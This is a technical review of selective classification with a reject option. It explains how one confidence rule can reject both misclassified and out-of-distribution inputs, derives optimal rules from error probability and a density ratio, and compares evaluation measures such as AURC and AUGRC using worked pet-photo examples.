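# Rejecting both misclassified and novel inputs with one rule

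## Two ways a classifier fails and the option to reject

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, a pet classifier might label each photograph "dog", "cat" or "rabbit". It can fail in two ways. It may label a dog as a cat, or it may label a car as a dog when a car has no correct label on the list. The reject option can in principle handle both cases. The system computes a confidence score for the label and, when the score is too low, withholds the label and passes the photograph to a person or a fallback procedure.

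The option to reject predates deep learning. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) dates it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970, and distinguishes two grounds for rejecting. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label. A photo of a fluffy dog from behind may lack whatever would tell it apart from a cat, and then more training photos do not help. The model may also be too simple to follow the boundary between the classes. Novelty rejection applies when an input differs too much from everything in the training data. Such inputs arise because training sets never cover every situation, sensors break, conditions drift, and some people construct inputs to mislead a classifier.

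"Differs too much" is vague, and most of the later literature uses a sharper division. A familiar input (in-distribution) comes from the distribution that produced the training data. A novel input (out-of-distribution, or OOD) belongs to none of the training classes, so every label the classifier can give is wrong. A shifted input (covariate shift) is neither, because it belongs to a known class but its appearance has changed, such as a blurred photo of a dog when the training photos are sharp.

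### From photograph to probability

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, set out the last steps of a neural network classifier in a few lines. The network turns the photograph into a vector of features z, the numbers in its last hidden layer. A final layer then computes one score per class, the logits v = Wz + b, with weights W and offsets b that come from training. The softmax function converts the logits of the K classes into probabilities:

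p_i = exp(v_i) / (exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_K))

Dividing by the sum forces the probabilities to add up to one, whatever the photograph shows. Some invented figures make the consequence visible.

| Photograph | Logits (dog, cat, rabbit) | Probabilities (dog, cat, rabbit) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 6, 2, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | dog |
| Ambiguous dog | 2, 2.2, 0 | 0.42, 0.52, 0.06 | cat |
| Blurred dog | 2.5, 1, 0 | 0.77, 0.17, 0.06 | dog |
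| Car | −1, −3.5, −5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | dog |

The car's three logits are all lower than the clear dog's, but this doesn't affect the softmax probabilities, which depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The car's gap of 2.5 between "dog" and "cat" is enough for a probability of 0.91.

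Ordinary training does not correct this, because it fits the probabilities to the labels of photos that all show a dog, a cat or a rabbit. Each output is therefore a conditional probability, the probability of one animal given that the photo shows one of the three. A photo of a car does not meet that condition, and the list of classes has no entry for photos that show none of these animals.

The effect also appears in real networks. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a handwritten-digit classifier and found that the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%. They explain that the exponential function turns small additions to the logits into large changes in the probabilities, so the probabilities are rarely spread evenly over the classes, even for inputs that belong to none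 of them.

### The threshold

The simplest confidence score is the largest class probability, called softmax confidence or maximum softmax probability (MSP). The system accepts the label if the score reaches a threshold t and rejects it otherwise. At t = 0.6, the pet system rejects the ambiguous dog, which it would have called a cat, and accepts the clear dog, the blurred dog, and the car. Only a threshold above 0.91 rejects the car, but it also rejects the blurred dog, whose label was right. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the general trade-off, in which a higher threshold means more rejections and the user has to balance the reject rate against the error rate.

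Other scores can replace softmax confidence. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) define a confidence score as any function meant to separate a classifier's failures from its correct predictions, whether it uses the model's uncertainty, a scorer trained for the purpose or a comparison with the training data. The choice of score affects which failures a system can catch. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that a rejector that filters inputs before they reach the classifier, without access to the classifier's output, is typically used only for novelty rejection. It can measure how far a photo is from the training photos, but it has no information about where the classifier tends to confuse dogs with cats.

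### Three groups of inputs, split in different ways

Leaving shifted inputs aside, every input to a trained classifier is either familiar and correctly labelled, familiar and wrongly labelled, or novel. Researchers have defined separate tasks that divide these three groups in different ways. *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples* (Cen, Luan and colleagues, 2023) compares the tasks' targets. Applied to the pet classifier, the comparison is as follows.

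| Task | Clear dog, labelled "dog" | Ambiguous dog, labelled "cat" | Car, labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | accept | reject | not in the test |
| Novelty detection | accept | accept | reject |
| Combined rejection problem | accept | reject | reject |

Selective classification, in which the system may decline to answer, traditionally has the same target as misclassification detection. Novelty detection covers both out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines open-set recognition as classifying inputs from known classes accurately while detecting inputs from unknown classes. According to Cen and colleagues, the two fields share one target and differ mostly in how researchers pick the test data, holding back some classes of a single dataset for open-set recognition and taking novel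 inputs from another dataset for out-of-distribution detection.

The dispute is about the middle column. It affects the usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random input from the "accept" side gets a higher score than a random input from the "reject" side, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The softmax confidences above were 0.98 for the clear dog, 0.52 for the ambiguous dog and 0.91 for the car. In novelty detection both dogs should score higher than the car, but only the clear dog does, so the AUROC is 50%. In the combined problem the clear dog should score higher than the other two photos, and it does, so the AUROC is 100% with the same scores. Giving a low score to a dog that the classifier has mislabelled lowers the AUROC in novelty detection but raises it in the combined problem.

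With real images the difference is smaller but still large. Cen and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image network, on the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset and took novel images from TinyImageNet. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 75.59% in novelty detection and 84.90% in the combined problem. The network labelled 73.28% of the familiar test images correctly. Confidence separated novel images fairly well from these correctly labelled images (84.69%), but hardly at all from the misclassified ones (50.64%). Weighting these two figures by the shares of correct and incorrect labels gives the novelty-detection result, 0.7328 × 84.69 + 0.2672 × 50.64 = 75.59. The misclassified images, about a quarter of the familiar ones, therefore account for the whole drop from 84.69% to 75.59%.

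The same paper found that the network's features for misclassified images resemble those for correctly classified images more than those for novel images. The overlap between misclassified and novel images arises later, from how the scores condense the features into a single number.

Xia and Bouganis point out that a new score can improve on softmax confidence in novelty detection by raising the scores of misclassified familiar inputs towards those of correctly classified ones, but the same change makes it worse at the combined problem. Jaeger and colleagues object to the novelty-detection protocol on similar grounds. Most novelty-detection papers state that they aim to catch the classifier's failures, but they test against an "outlier" label that does not depend on whether the classifier was right. Jaeger and colleagues accept this label for anomaly detection, where there is no underlying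 classification task and so no wrong label to catch. For tests of novel classes, they propose removing the misclassified familiar inputs so that they do not affect how a score performs.

The combined division seems right for a system whose users act on the labels, since a wrong label is wrong whatever its cause. But the two failures may not be equally bad. Calling a car a dog may do more or less harm than calling a dog a cat. Xia and Bouganis therefore give each failure a relative weight. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) do the same in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. They also show that, for known distributions, the optimal rule depends on the chance of a wrong label and on how likely the input is to be novel.

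The blurred dog has no column of its own, and under novelty detection its treatment depends on whether the tester regards blur as a departure from the training data. Jaeger and colleagues call that question highly subjective. In their example of a classifier for apes and bears, apes of a breed missing from the training photos are shifted inputs, while a meerkat or a house number belongs to neither class. Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, consider only whether the label is correct. Their ideal rejector accepts the blurred dog if the classifier has called it a dog and rejects it if the classifier has called it a cat. In their tests on CIFAR-10, however, stronger corruption made it steadily harder to separate right labels from wrong ones, and known classes from unseen ones.

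### One problem under several names

According to *RCL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), researchers studied the two kinds of rejection together in the last century, well before deep learning, as ambiguity rejection and distance rejection. The term "distance rejection" dates to Dubuisson and Masson (1993).

For neural networks, the starting point is Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), which proposed softmax confidence as a baseline for both problems and tested it on each separately. The first test measured how well the score separated correct from incorrect predictions, and the AUROC was 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. The second measured how well it separated test images from images outside the dataset. With photographs of scenes as the outside images, the AUROC was 95% for the CIFAR-10 network and 91% for the CIFAR-100 network. The probabilities were poor as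 literal measures of confidence, since the digit network still averaged 86% confidence on the digits it misclassified. They were useful for ranking because correct predictions tended to get even higher values.

Two details of that paper anticipate later arguments. First, it describes the familiar inputs in the second test once as all test images and once as only the correctly classified ones. The descriptions differ by the misclassified images, which are the group in the middle column. Second, it used "out-of-distribution" more broadly than is now common. Its weakest result, 61%, came from a program that tags words with their part of speech, trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs. The program could still tag these inputs correctly, since a noun in a weblog is still a noun, so they would now be called shifted.

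*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and with repurposing existing datasets to test it. Detecting misclassified inputs and detecting out-of-distribution inputs then developed separately, each with its own benchmarks and methods. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) recombines them under the name "unknown detection". "Unknown" describes individual inputs rather than classes, so a dog misclassified as a cat is an unknown even if the training set contained many dogs. The paper gives the example of a classifier of lions and tigers that may also receive images of leopards and automobiles, and that refers the input to a user whenever its confidence falls below the threshold.

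Xia and Bouganis adopted the problem but preferred the name "selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data", or SCOD, because it emphasizes the classifier's own task. Narasimhan and colleagues treat the two names as equivalent and use SCOD. Cen and colleagues write "unified open-set recognition" and credit the problem to Kim and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues write "unified failure detection" and credit the recent call for it to Jaeger and colleagues. The scope also varies slightly. Jaeger and colleagues included shifted inputs, the 2024 definition of unified failure detection covers only familiar and novel ones, and Zhu and Zhang included shifted inputs again a year later.

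Researchers have a shared definition for rejecting misclassified and novel inputs, but they still test the two abilities separately. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) offers a rule that can reject both kinds of input at once, but it measures each ability separately and leaves joint measurement to future work. In March 2026, Li, Sha and colleagues still found in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that most work treats the two as separate problems.

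## Theory: the best rejection rule when the distributions are known

Suppose the designer of the pet classifier knew how often each kind of photo occurs among familiar inputs and among novel ones, and how probable each label is for each photo. The designer would still have to decide which photos to reject, because a photo that looks like a dog may show a dog, a cat that resembles one, or no pet at all. Several papers derive the best rule for this ideal case. Designers cannot use the rule directly because the distributions are unknown in practice, but its form shows what a confidence score has to contain.

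The rule uses two functions. The first, r(x), is the probability that the label for photograph x is wrong if x is a familiar input. The second is the density ratio g(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x), where p_in is the density of familiar inputs and p_out is the density of novel ones. For example, g(x) = 0.1 means that photos like x are ten times as common within the familiar group as within the novel group. The ratio does not depend on the sizes of the two groups. It is infinite where familiar photos never occur.

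### The cheaper choice at each photograph

Narasimhan and colleagues start from a total cost with three parts:

cost = (1 − c_in − c_out) · P(the system accepts a wrong label | familiar input)
 + c_in · P(the system rejects | familiar input)
 + c_out · P(the system accepts | novel input)

The constants c_in and c_out lie between 0 and 1, and the three weights add up to one. Accepting a correct label and rejecting a novel input both have zero loss. Rejecting a familiar input has a loss of c_in even if its label would have been wrong, because someone has to deal with the input either way.

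The decision at one photograph has no effect on the cost at any other, so the total is lowest when the system takes the cheaper option at each x separately. Rejecting x costs

c_in · p_in(x),

because only familiar inputs make a rejection costly. Accepting x costs

(1 − c_in − c_out) · p_in(x) · r(x) + c_out · p_out(x).

The two terms add up because an accepted photo can fail as a mislabelled familiar input or as a novel input, and never as both. The system should reject when accepting is dearer. Dividing both sides by p_in(x) gives Lemma 3.1 of the paper (where the letter r stands for the rejector, not for the error probability). Reject x when

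(1 − c_in − c_out) · r(x) + c_out · g(x) > c_in.

If p_in(x) = 0, rejecting costs nothing and the system always rejects.

The choice of label affects only r(x), so the best classifier still picks the most probable class, as it would without a reject option. This makes r(x) one minus the probability of that class. A designer who knew the distributions could build the classifier first and add the rejection rule afterwards without losing optimality.

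### Two older rules as special cases

With c_out = 0, accepting a novel input carries no penalty and the density ratio drops out of the rule. The system then rejects when r(x) > c_in / (1 − c_in), which is Chow's rule. At c_in = 0.2 the limit is 0.25, so the system rejects any predicted label whose probability is below 0.75. At c_in = 0.5 or more the limit is at least one and the system never rejects, because the penalty for rejecting is at least as large as the penalty for a certain error.

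When c_in + c_out = 1, the weight on wrong labels is zero, so the system rejects if g(x) > c_in / (1 − c_in), regardless of how likely the classifier is to be right. This density-ratio test is the ideal form of novelty detection, and it accepts a dog mislabelled as a cat as readily as a correctly labelled one. A classical result of Neyman and Pearson shows that no test separates two known distributions better.

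Chow's rule rejects ambiguous inputs and the density-ratio test rejects novel ones, which are the two grounds for rejection that Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish. Every setting between the two extremes needs both functions.

With c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.3, a weight of 0.5 is left for wrong labels, so the rule rejects x when 0.5 · r(x) + 0.3 · g(x) exceeds 0.2. The figures below are invented, and r(x) is one minus the softmax confidence, on the assumption that this confidence equals the true probability of the label.

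| Photograph | Softmax confidence | g(x) | 0.5 · r(x) | 0.3 · g(x) | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in good light | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.055 | accept |
| Rabbit half hidden in grass | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.030 | 0.255 | reject |
| Plush toy dog | 0.98 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.300 | 0.310 | reject |
| Small dog in a costume | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.090 | 0.215 | reject |

The rule rejects the hidden rabbit because it is ambiguous and the plush toy because it is novel. It also rejects the dog in a costume, although neither of the dog's terms reaches 0.2 alone. To see why, suppose that among 1,000 familiar and 1,000 novel photos, 100 of the familiar ones look like this one. Since g = 0.3, 30 of the novel ones do too, and since r = 0.25, the classifier mislabels 25 of the 100 familiar ones. Accepting all 130 photos gives a loss of 25 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.3 = 21.5, while rejecting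 them all gives a smaller loss of 100 × 0.2 = 20.

The optimal rule's limit is 0.4 for r(x) when g(x) is zero, and about 0.67 for g(x) when r(x) is zero. A system that tested r(x) and g(x) separately against these limits would accept this dog. On a plot of r against g, the two separate tests accept a rectangle of inputs, while the optimal rule accepts only the triangle below the rectangle's diagonal.

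Solving the inequality for the confidence shows that, with these costs, the system accepts a label when its softmax confidence is at least 0.6 + 0.6 · g(x). Narasimhan and colleagues therefore describe the optimal rule as softmax thresholding with a threshold that varies by input. The threshold is 0.66 for the cat, 0.78 for the dog in a costume, and 1.2 for the plush toy. The system always rejects the plush toy because confidence cannot exceed 1.

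### What the cost constants contain

The share of novel inputs, π, does not appear explicitly in this rule because the constants depend on it. When novel inputs are rare, the rule should give less weight to detecting them.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, bring it into the open. They attach a loss to each outcome. Rejecting a familiar input costs ε₁, accepting a novel one costs ε₂ and rejecting a novel one costs ε₃, with ε₂ larger than ε₃. For accepted familiar inputs they allow any classification loss, and r(x) becomes the expected loss at x. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so r(x) is again the error probability. The same comparison at each x leads to the rule: reject when

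r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > ε₁.

The difference ε₂ − ε₃ is how much rejecting a novel input, rather than accepting it, reduces the loss. When π = 0, the second term is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

Dividing the numerical rule above by 0.5 gives r(x) + 0.6 · g(x) > 0.4. The loss from a rejection is thus 0.4 times the loss from a wrong label. The meaning of the 0.6 weight depends on π. If half of all inputs are novel, then π/(1 − π) = 1, and rejecting a novel input reduces the loss by 0.6 times the loss from a wrong label. If one input in ten is novel, the ratio is 1/9, and the same weight implies a reduction of 5.4 times the loss from a wrong label. c_out therefore depends on both how bad a failure on a novel input is and how often novel inputs occur, so a designer who chose it by severity alone would get the wrong rule. How to proceed when π is unknown is a separate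 problem.

### Limits in place of costs

Costs are hard to state because, as Franc and colleagues noted in 2023, the classification loss and the costs of rejection often have different physical units. They proposed two formulations that replace the costs with limits. Both minimise the error rate among accepted familiar inputs and require the system to accept at least a given share of familiar inputs. One also caps the share of novel inputs that the system may accept, while the other sets a minimum precision, the share of accepted inputs that are familiar. In both, the best score again has the form r(x) + μ · g(x), and the limits determine the weight μ and the threshold.

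A small example in the paper uses distributions simple enough for exact calculation. Each input is a single number. The three familiar classes follow bell curves centred at −1, 1 and 3, each with variance 1. Novel inputs cluster around 3, with variance 0.2, and make up a quarter of all inputs. The system must accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones.

| Score | Error rate among accepted familiar inputs | AUROC, novel against familiar |
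|---|---|---|
| r(x) alone | cannot meet the limits | 0.76 |
| g(x) alone | 0.157 | 0.88 |
| r(x) + 0.2 · g(x) | 0.143 | 0.86 |
| r(x) + μ · g(x), best μ | 0.133 | 0.88 |

Using r(x) alone fails because most of the novel inputs lie where the risk of a wrong label is low. At x = 3, the centre of a familiar class, a label is wrong only about 9% of the time, but novel inputs are about five times as dense as familiar ones. At x = 1, a label is wrong about 24% of the time, but there are almost no novel inputs. A system that ranks inputs by r(x) accepts those near 3 before those near 1, and so accepts most of the novel inputs. Using g(x) alone meets the limits and separates novel from familiar inputs as well as the best combination does, but it leaves more wrong labels among the accepted inputs.

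When a minimum precision of 90% replaced the cap on novel inputs, the best combination had an error rate of 0.129. The error rate improved slightly because the new limit is looser. At 70% acceptance, with a quarter of the inputs novel, 90% precision allows the system to accept about 23% of the novel inputs instead of 20%.

Narasimhan and colleagues also treat a limit on the total share of inputs that the system may reject, since a hospital or a call centre can only check so many cases by hand. The user gives a relative cost c_fn for accepting a novel input, and wrong labels get the weight 1 − c_fn. Every rejection, of whatever kind, now uses up some of the budget. If λ is the price of a unit of budget, the system should reject when

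(1 − c_fn) · r(x) + (c_fn − λπ) · g(x) > λ(1 − π).

This is Lemma 3.1 with different constants. (The paper's appendix swaps c_in and c_out here.) The weight on g(x) is smaller than c_fn because rejecting a novel input now counts towards the limit on rejections. The weight can be negative when novel inputs are common, accepting them carries a small penalty and few rejections are allowed. The system then does better to use its rejections on familiar inputs that it has probably mislabelled.

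### Why the boundary is a straight line

An exchange argument in the 2023 paper proves that the limits lead to a weighted sum, so the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs in the plane of g and r is a straight line. A numerical case can illustrate the argument.

In an optimal system, a straight line must separate the accepted inputs from the rejected ones, apart from inputs that lie exactly on it. For example, suppose a system accepts inputs with g = 0.3 and r = 0.3, but rejects those with g = 0 and r = 0.5 and those with g = 0.5 and r = 0. The two rejected kinds average g = 0.25 and r = 0.25. The system could swap some of the inputs it accepts for rejected ones that include the same number of familiar inputs, half from each kind. It would then accept as many familiar inputs as before but fewer wrong labels and fewer novel inputs, so the original system was not optimal. Such a swap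 is possible whenever no straight line separates the accepted inputs from the rejected ones.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, give the slope of that line for a formulation close to the one Xia and Bouganis proposed. The user chooses a minimum acceptance rate a for familiar inputs and a relative cost α for accepting novel ones. The system then minimises

(1 − α) · (error rate among accepted familiar inputs) + α · (share of novel inputs accepted).

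An optimal system need not accept more than the required share a. If it did, it could turn away a random part of everything it accepts until the share fell to a. That would leave the error rate among accepted familiar inputs unchanged, and it could only lower the number of novel inputs accepted. With the accepted share fixed at a, the error rate is the total of accepted errors divided by a constant, and the whole objective becomes a sum over inputs. The system should then fill its quota with the inputs that cost least per familiar input accepted. Ranking by that cost is the same as ranking by

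s(x) = r(x) + [α · a / (1 − α)] · g(x),

and the system accepts the inputs with the lowest s(x) until it has reached the share a. With r on the vertical axis, the boundary has the slope −α · a / (1 − α). For α = 0.5 and a minimum acceptance rate of 90%, the weight on g(x) is 0.9. At α = 1 wrong labels no longer count and the score is g(x) alone.

The only complication is inputs that score exactly on the boundary, because the system may have to accept some of them at random. Suppose familiar inputs come in only two kinds, equally common, and the system must accept 70% of them. It accepts every input of the kind with the better score, which gives 50%, and a random 40% of the other kind, which gives the remaining 20%. When scores vary continuously, almost no input falls exactly on the boundary, so the system doesn't need the random step.

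The weight in this formula does not depend on π or anything else about the distributions. An appendix to the 2024 paper contains a comparison with a limit on the total share of accepted inputs, familiar and novel together. That version also leads to a weighted sum of r(x) and g(x), but its weight depends on π and has no closed formula. This is a practical reason to state the limit in terms of familiar inputs, because the share of novel inputs is rarely known and may change from month to month. A clinic or company with a fixed number of human checkers may still care more about total rejections, but it cannot guarantee a given total without some idea of π.

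### An unseen class that softmax confidence misses

These results imply that softmax confidence alone cannot be optimal in general, since it leaves out g(x). Narasimhan and colleagues show that it can do badly even in a setting that looks favourable to it, where all novel inputs come from a single class of the same problem that was left out of the training data.

In this example, the omitted class is foxes. Each photo has a true probability of showing a dog, a cat, a rabbit or a fox. The outputs of a network trained only on pets are conditional on the photo showing a pet, so its output for each pet is the true probability divided by one minus the probability of a fox. In the table, the four photos are equally common and the network has learned its task perfectly.

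| Photograph | True dog | True cat | True rabbit | True fox | Softmax confidence | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet in fog | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Fox, equally unlike all three pets | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 34 |
| Clear dog | 0.9702 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Fox that resembles a dog | 0.0294 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 34 |

The first two rows correspond to the example in the paper. The three known classes are equally likely, so the confidence is one third however probable the fox is, and a threshold on confidence accepts both photos or rejects both. The paper uses c_in + c_out = 1, so the best decision depends only on the fox's probability. With equal costs, the system should accept the pet in fog and reject the fox, which no threshold on confidence can do.

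Their formal statement covers any threshold one might pick. If it is low enough for the system to accept these inputs, they choose a distribution in which nearly all of them are foxes. If it is high enough for the system to reject them, they choose one in which nearly all are pets. (The printed proof exchanges "accept" and "reject", but this does not affect the argument.)

Setting c_in + c_out = 1 weakens the example as evidence about the combined problem, because wrong labels then have zero cost and the optimal rule accepts a photo on which the classifier can only guess. With the earlier costs of 0.2 and 0.3, the pet in fog scores about 0.34 and the system should reject it along with the fox, which a threshold on confidence can also achieve. In the last two rows of the table, however, the clear dog scores about 0.01 and the fox that resembles a dog about 10, yet both have a softmax confidence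 of 0.98. Every confidence threshold therefore still differs from the optimal rule when wrong labels count.

Narasimhan and colleagues add that in this setting the optimal system rejects an input when its softmax confidence is above a certain threshold, the opposite of normal practice. The threshold differs for each input and is proportional to the true probability of the most likely pet. For the fox that resembles a dog, the true probability of "dog" is about 0.03, but the softmax confidence is 0.98, about 33 times as large, because the network has no class for foxes. Such a large inflation is a sign of a fox, but the confidence alone is not enough to tell whether it is inflated.

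Replacing softmax confidence with the largest logit does not solve the problem. The largest logit keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, but it contains no information about the distribution of novel inputs, and the paper shows that it can fail in the same setting. These constructed cases prove that no guarantee is possible for softmax confidence, but they don't show how often real data look like this. On the images that Cen and colleagues tested, softmax confidence still did fairly well in the combined problem.

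### One score from two quantities

The optimal system handles both failures by comparing one number, the weighted sum, with one threshold, so it does not need a separate detector for novel inputs. Any increasing function of the weighted sum would lead to the same decisions. The number must depend on both r(x) and g(x), because inputs with the same r(x) can differ in g(x), as the two photos with a confidence of 0.98 do.

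The score also has to be built for a particular user. If one user's weight on g(x) is 0.6, the plush toy dog scores 0.62 and the hidden rabbit 0.51, so the toy is rejected first. If another user's weight is 0.2, the toy scores 0.22 and the rabbit 0.47, so the rabbit is rejected first. No fixed score can be optimal for both users, whatever thresholds they set. For this reason, Franc and colleagues recommend in their 2023 paper that a method output two scores and leave the weighting until the requirements are known. Even a single user may need to change the weighting. In the 2024 formula, the weight on g(x) is proportional to the minimum acceptance rate, so a user who lowers that rate from 90% to 45% should halve the weight as well as move the threshold.

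SIRC, the method of Xia and Bouganis, multiplies its two scores, whereas the optimal rule adds them. Franc and colleagues (2024) conclude that SIRC is not optimal in general, even when its scores are the true r(x) and g(x). This does not settle which combination works better with the rough substitutes available in practice, where a weighted sum is not guaranteed to be optimal either.

The main obstacle is that r(x) and g(x) are unknown. The linear rule holds for any fixed classifier, even an imperfect one, as long as r(x) is that classifier's true error probability. Softmax confidence gives an estimate of r(x) based on labelled training data. No similar estimate is available for g(x), because p_out describes inputs that the training data do not contain.

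The theory assumes that every input comes from either a familiar or a novel distribution, but a blurred photo of a dog comes from neither. If the designer treats blurred photos as novel, every accepted one counts as a failure, even when the label is right. If the designer treats them as familiar, p_in and r(x) have to describe blurred photos as well, and a training set of sharp photos does not provide that information.

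## Measurement: counting both kinds of failure in one error rate

Because r(x) and g(x) are unknown in practice, researchers evaluate a confidence score on a test set of familiar and novel inputs. They sort the inputs by confidence, lower the threshold step by step, and count the failures among the accepted inputs. At each threshold, coverage is the fraction of inputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them.

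For the combined rejection problem, Xia and Bouganis define selective risk with a relative weight β between 0 and 1. An accepted misclassified input costs β, an accepted novel input costs 1 − β, and a correct prediction costs nothing. If the system at threshold t accepts A(t) inputs, of which M(t) are misclassified and N(t) are novel, its selective risk is

R(t) = [β · M(t) + (1 − β) · N(t)] / A(t).

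Unlike the objective that Narasimhan and colleagues minimise, this formula does not penalise rejection. A system could get a very low selective risk by rejecting almost every input, so selective risk means little without the coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, instead reports the coverage that a system reaches at a given target risk.

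Both figures are useful to someone who already knows the operating point. To compare methods in general, most papers plot selective risk against coverage at every threshold and report the area under this risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better.

### Ten inputs in order of confidence

Suppose the pet classifier receives ten photographs. Two are novel (N), and of the other eight, it labels six correctly (C) and misclassifies two (M). The table lists the photographs in order of decreasing confidence, and each row gives the result of accepting that photograph and all those above it. Every failure counts as 1, so the error rate is twice the selective risk at β = 0.5.

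| Rank | Photograph | Accepted failures | Selective risk | Accepted failures / all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | N | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 4 | C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | C | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6 | M | 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 7 | C | 2 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 8 | C | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | M | 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 10 | N | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The AURC is the mean of the selective risks, which is 0.239 here. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same formula. If the order were random, the expected risk would be 0.40 at every coverage, so the expected AURC would also be 0.40. A perfect order, with all four failures at the bottom, would have an AURC of 0.113.

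The same ranking has two AUROCs. A correct prediction has higher confidence than a failure in 18 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC for separating correct predictions from failures is 0.75. A familiar photo ranks above a novel one in 10 of 16 pairs, so the AUROC for separating familiar photos from novel ones is 0.625. The last column of the table is the basis of AUGRC, a newer measure whose supporters object to AURC.

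### The weight of a confident failure

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that selective risk is the wrong quantity to average over thresholds. It describes only the predictions that a system has accepted, which is useful to a patient who has received one. A developer comparing methods wants to know how often undetected failures occur among all inputs, including those the system rejects.

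Failures at earlier ranks add more to the AURC. A failure at rank k raises the selective risk at rank k and at every later rank, so with n inputs it adds (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n) / n to the AURC. In the example, the novel photo at rank 3 adds 0.143, which is 60% of the AURC. The misclassified photos at ranks 6 and 9 add 0.065 and 0.021, and the novel photo at rank 10 adds 0.010.

The imbalance is greater in a large test set. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) proves that the AURC equals an error rate in which each error is weighted by −ln(u), where u is the share of inputs with at least as much confidence as the error. The weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the ranking, 4.6 at the edge of the top 1% and 9.2 at the edge of the top 0.01%, and it has no upper limit.

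As a result, AURC can improve when the ranking gets worse. If the ten photos came in the order C C C C F F F F C C, with F for a failure of either kind, the AUROC for failure against correct would fall from 0.75 to 0.67. But the AURC would improve from 0.239 to 0.231, because the failure near the top would be gone. Traub and colleagues constructed a similar case with 20 predictions, in which one score has a better AURC than another despite having lower accuracy and a lower AUROC.

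They also found the reversal on real images. On the CIFAR-10 test set they compared DeepGamblers, which trains a network with an extra "abstain" output, with a score that averages several passes through a network while randomly switching units off. DeepGamblers had the higher accuracy and the better ranking, but the other method had the better AURC. The DeepGamblers network made 446 errors, and the four most confident caused the first four peaks of its risk-coverage curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. Many of the most confident errors of both methods were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so a method may get a better AURC by being less confident on a few such images.

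Excess AURC was an earlier attempt to remove the influence of the classifier's accuracy from the measure. It subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, which in the example leaves 0.239 − 0.113 = 0.126. Some of the accuracy's influence remains. In a large test set with failure rate e, a random ranking has an excess AURC of −(1 − e) · ln(1 − e). This is 0.049 at a failure rate of 5% and 0.306 at 40%, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases.

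Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

1. It should reflect both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the confidence ranking.
2. It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
3. Its treatment of the ranking should be easy to interpret, as AUROC's is, and depend on how many swaps separate the ranking from a perfect one.
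4. It should work with any confidence score, including scores that are not probabilities.
5. It should allow other error functions than right or wrong, for example when classes are very unequal in size.

AURC and excess AURC fail the second and third requirements. AUROC for separating failures from correct predictions fails the first because it ignores how many failures there are, and it handles only right-or-wrong errors. The Brier score, which measures how close predicted probabilities are to the outcomes, needs probabilities as input and combines the accuracy of their values with the quality of their ranking.

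### Dividing by all inputs

Their alternative, generalized risk, divides the number of accepted failures by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. In the ten-photo table, it is the mean of the last column, 0.160. A failure at rank k adds (n − k + 1)/n², a weight that falls linearly with rank. (The paper's appendix has n − k − 1, which would make the last weight negative.) The novel photo at rank 3 adds 0.08, half of the total instead of 60%. On the reordered list, AUGRC rises from 0.160 to 0.180, in agreement with AUROC.

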